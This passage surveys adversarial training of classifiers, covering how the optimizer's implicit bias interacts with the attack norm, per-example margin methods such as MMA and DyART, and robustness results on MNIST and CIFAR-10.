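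*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, by Li, Fang and colleagues, shows that in the linear case the loss has a unique finite minimizer if the radius $\varepsilon$ exceeds the data's largest possible input margin. Every classifier then has a negative robust output margin on some example, and scaling up its weights increases the loss on that example. The weights therefore no longer grow without limit, so the theorem about their direction does not apply.

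### When the optimizer and the attack favour different norms

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has a simple formula. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the output margin by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $w$, so

$$q_i^{\varepsilon}(w) = y_i\, w \cdot x_i - \varepsilon \|w\|_*.$$

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that steepest descent in any $L_r$ norm (with infinitely small steps) maximizes the smallest of these values divided by $\|w\|_r$, if the data permit robustness at radius $\varepsilon$. An equivalent problem is to minimize

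$$\|w\|_r + \lambda \|w\|_*$$

while keeping every ordinary output margin at least 1, where $\lambda$ grows with $\varepsilon$. The first term comes from the optimizer and the second from the attack.

For a linear classifier under L2 attacks, the attack penalty and the implicit bias of gradient descent both use the L2 norm, so adversarial training leaves the limiting direction unchanged. Lv and Zhu also obtain the max-margin direction of the original data for deep linear networks. Under L-infinity attacks, the penalty uses the dual norm, L1, and the direction can change. For example, with training points $(2, 1)$ labelled $+1$ and $(-2, -1)$ labelled $-1$, gradient descent converges to the direction $(2 - \varepsilon,\, 1 - \varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1. Its L-infinity input margin rises from 1.67 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 1.75 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and to 2, the largest possible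 value, at $\varepsilon = 1$. Coordinate descent, which favours a small L1 norm, gives the best direction, $(1, 0)$, at every radius.

Both methods meet the constraint on the training data, so the difference matters mainly for new inputs, where a training constraint alone guarantees little. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) considers the extreme case of random training labels and finds that memorizing adversarial examples then requires a much more complicated decision boundary. A network that memorized them would be robust on its training data but no better than guessing on new data.

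Tsilivis and colleagues use a bound on the gap between training and test robustness to explain why the norm matters. An L-infinity attack on $d$-dimensional inputs adds a term to this bound that is proportional to $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ if training controls the L1 norm, and to $\varepsilon \sqrt d\, \|w\|_2$ if it controls the L2 norm. If the labels come from a linear rule with four weights of 1 and 508 weights of 0, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ is 4 for the L1 norm and about 45 for the L2 norm. If all 512 weights are 1, both factors are 512.

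In the paper's experiments, the penalty for a mismatch was larger than these bounds suggest. The inputs were Gaussian in 512 dimensions, with labels from a dense linear rule. Without attacks, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps between training and test accuracy. With L-infinity adversarial training on few examples, the gap in robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent. Gradient descent on a diagonal linear network, which like coordinate descent favours a small L1 norm, avoided much of this penalty.

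Matching the attack's dual norm is not always best. When the inputs were sparse and the labelling rule was dense, coordinate descent did not outperform gradient descent. The advantage of matching also disappears at the largest radius the data allow, where every classifier that meets the constraint is optimal for every optimizer norm.

The evidence shows that the choice of optimizer matters for neural networks, but not that the linear rule predicts which optimizer will do better. Tsilivis and colleagues trained bias-free ReLU networks with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 2 and 7, using 250 MNIST images and L-infinity perturbations of radius 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100 percent robust training accuracy. On test images, sign descent's robust accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher on average over three runs. With ordinary training, the two optimizers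 differed little in robustness.

This is the opposite of what the linear rule would suggest, since sign descent matches L-infinity attacks even less well than gradient descent does. In convolutional networks with bias terms, the ranking reversed and gradient descent gave better test robustness. Its advantage tended to grow with larger radii and fewer training images. *Flavors of Margin* leaves open whether knowledge of the optimizers' implicit biases can reduce the data needed for robust training.

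Training time matters too. In the MNIST experiment, gradient descent led to robust overfitting, in which test robustness falls late in training while training robustness continues to improve. Sign descent did not show this effect. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the optimizer's bias late in training may contribute to it, but they do not establish the cause.

### A separate radius for each example

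A fixed radius treats every example alike, although some lie much closer to another class than others. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, propose Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, which increases each example's distance to the boundary up to a cap $d_{\max}$. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i \text{ correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - \gamma_{\text{in}}(\theta; x_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{i \text{ wrong}} \ell_i(\theta),$$

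where $\ell_i$ is an ordinary classification loss and $\beta$ sets its weight. Once an example is $d_{\max}$ away from the boundary, it no longer contributes to the first sum.

Training by gradient descent requires the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights. Let $\delta^*$ be the *shortest successful perturbation*, the smallest change that takes $x$ to the boundary. If a small weight update raises the output margin at $x + \delta^*$ by some amount, an attacker has to move farther by that amount divided by the slope of the output there. For a single output and the L2 norm, this gives

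$$\nabla_\theta\, \gamma_{\text{in}}(\theta; x) = \frac{y\, \nabla_\theta f(\theta; x + \delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x f(\theta; x + \delta^*)\|_2}.$$

Ding and colleagues derive the general version for smooth functions with a unique $\delta^*$. (Their printed formula omits a minus sign, but their algorithm moves the weights in the right direction.) For ReLU networks, they prove the weaker result that a suitable step lowering the loss at $x + \delta^*$ also increases the distance.

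The gradient is therefore a positive multiple of the one ordinary training would use, but evaluated at the boundary instead of at the training input. In the lopsided two-neuron network of the first section, the boundary is at $-1/3$ and the nearest example is at $-1$. The formula gives the gradient $(0.22, -0.67, -0.22, 0.67)$ for $(w_1, b_1, w_2, b_2)$. A step of 0.1 times this gradient moves the boundary to $-0.24$ and raises the input margin from 0.67 to 0.76.

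Scaling up the weights can improve ordinary cross-entropy but not this objective. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* (Liu and Chan, 2022) addresses this weakness of cross-entropy with an "effective margin", a score difference normalized so that the size of the weights does not affect it.

To approximate $\delta^*$ in a deep network, Ding and colleagues first run PGD at the radius stored for the example, then search along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. The distance to that point becomes the example's new radius. They also replace the score difference with cross-entropy for stability and give one third of the weight to the loss on unmodified images. Without the term for unmodified images, the loss became so flat around the inputs that good perturbations were hard to find with PGD.

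### What a fixed radius does to nearby and distant examples

Ding and colleagues also analyse how ordinary adversarial training affects an example's distance to the decision boundary. If the training radius $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the current distance, lowering the worst loss within the radius raises a lower bound on the distance. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, the worst point is already misclassified, and lowering its loss raises only an upper bound, so the boundary may even move closer to the example.

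Distances to the decision boundary were estimated with an L2 attack on 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training with a fixed radius of 2.5, the attack still found 37.8 percent of the images within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4 percent after MMA training with a cap of 3. Neither network came close to meeting its target on every training image, so neither had the guarantee that zero robust training error would provide.

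The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images under L-infinity attacks of different sizes. TRADES is an adversarial training method with separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Fixed radius 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
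| Radius growing to 24/255 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

Training at 24/255 from the start left the network barely better than guessing among ten classes. Growing the radius over the first 50 epochs avoided this failure, as the analysis predicts, because the radius starts below most examples' distances to the decision boundary. The main benefit of MMA training was that the cap could be very large without much loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs. TRADES was clearly more robust to attacks of size 4/255 and 8/255.

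### Simple and complex distance estimates

Estimating distances with less computation can produce robustness that disappears under a stronger attack. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two losses that aim to enlarge input margins. The simple one uses Elsayed and colleagues' linear estimate of the distance, which divides by the size of the input gradient, and treats that size as a constant during weight updates.

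The complex method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), searches repeatedly for the nearest point on the decision boundary and computes how the distance to it changes with the network's weights. It also gives more importance to examples with small distances, and it starts after a period of ordinary training. Brooks and colleagues added several of these features to the simple loss one by one, using a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity attacks of 8/255.

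APGD-CE, an improved version of PGD that follows the cross-entropy gradient, is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The table shows the version of each method that did best under APGD-CE.

| Training | No attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Simple loss after ordinary training, with more weight on small distances | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
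| Simple loss with a search for the nearest boundary point | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

AutoAttack fools the best simple variant on almost every image, so the variant's decision boundary is within 8/255 of nearly all of them. APGD-CE often fails to find that boundary, which makes the variant appear much more robust than DyART when APGD-CE is the only attack used. DyART remains robust under both attacks, but its ordinary accuracy is 16 percentage points lower.

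Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART does better because its gradients of the distance are more accurate. A plausible mechanism is that the simple loss holds the denominator constant, so larger scores appear to increase the distance even though scaling up the scores does not move the boundary. Large scores can also make the cross-entropy gradient too small for an attack to follow, the same failure that van den Beemt and colleagues found after very long training. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation.

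They also conclude that estimating the distance more accurately does not necessarily improve robustness. They base this on the APGD-CE results, because AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to almost zero for every variant of the simple loss. The MMA results come from repeated PGD attacks and attacks transferred from other models, not from AutoAttack, so they too are upper bounds on robust accuracy.
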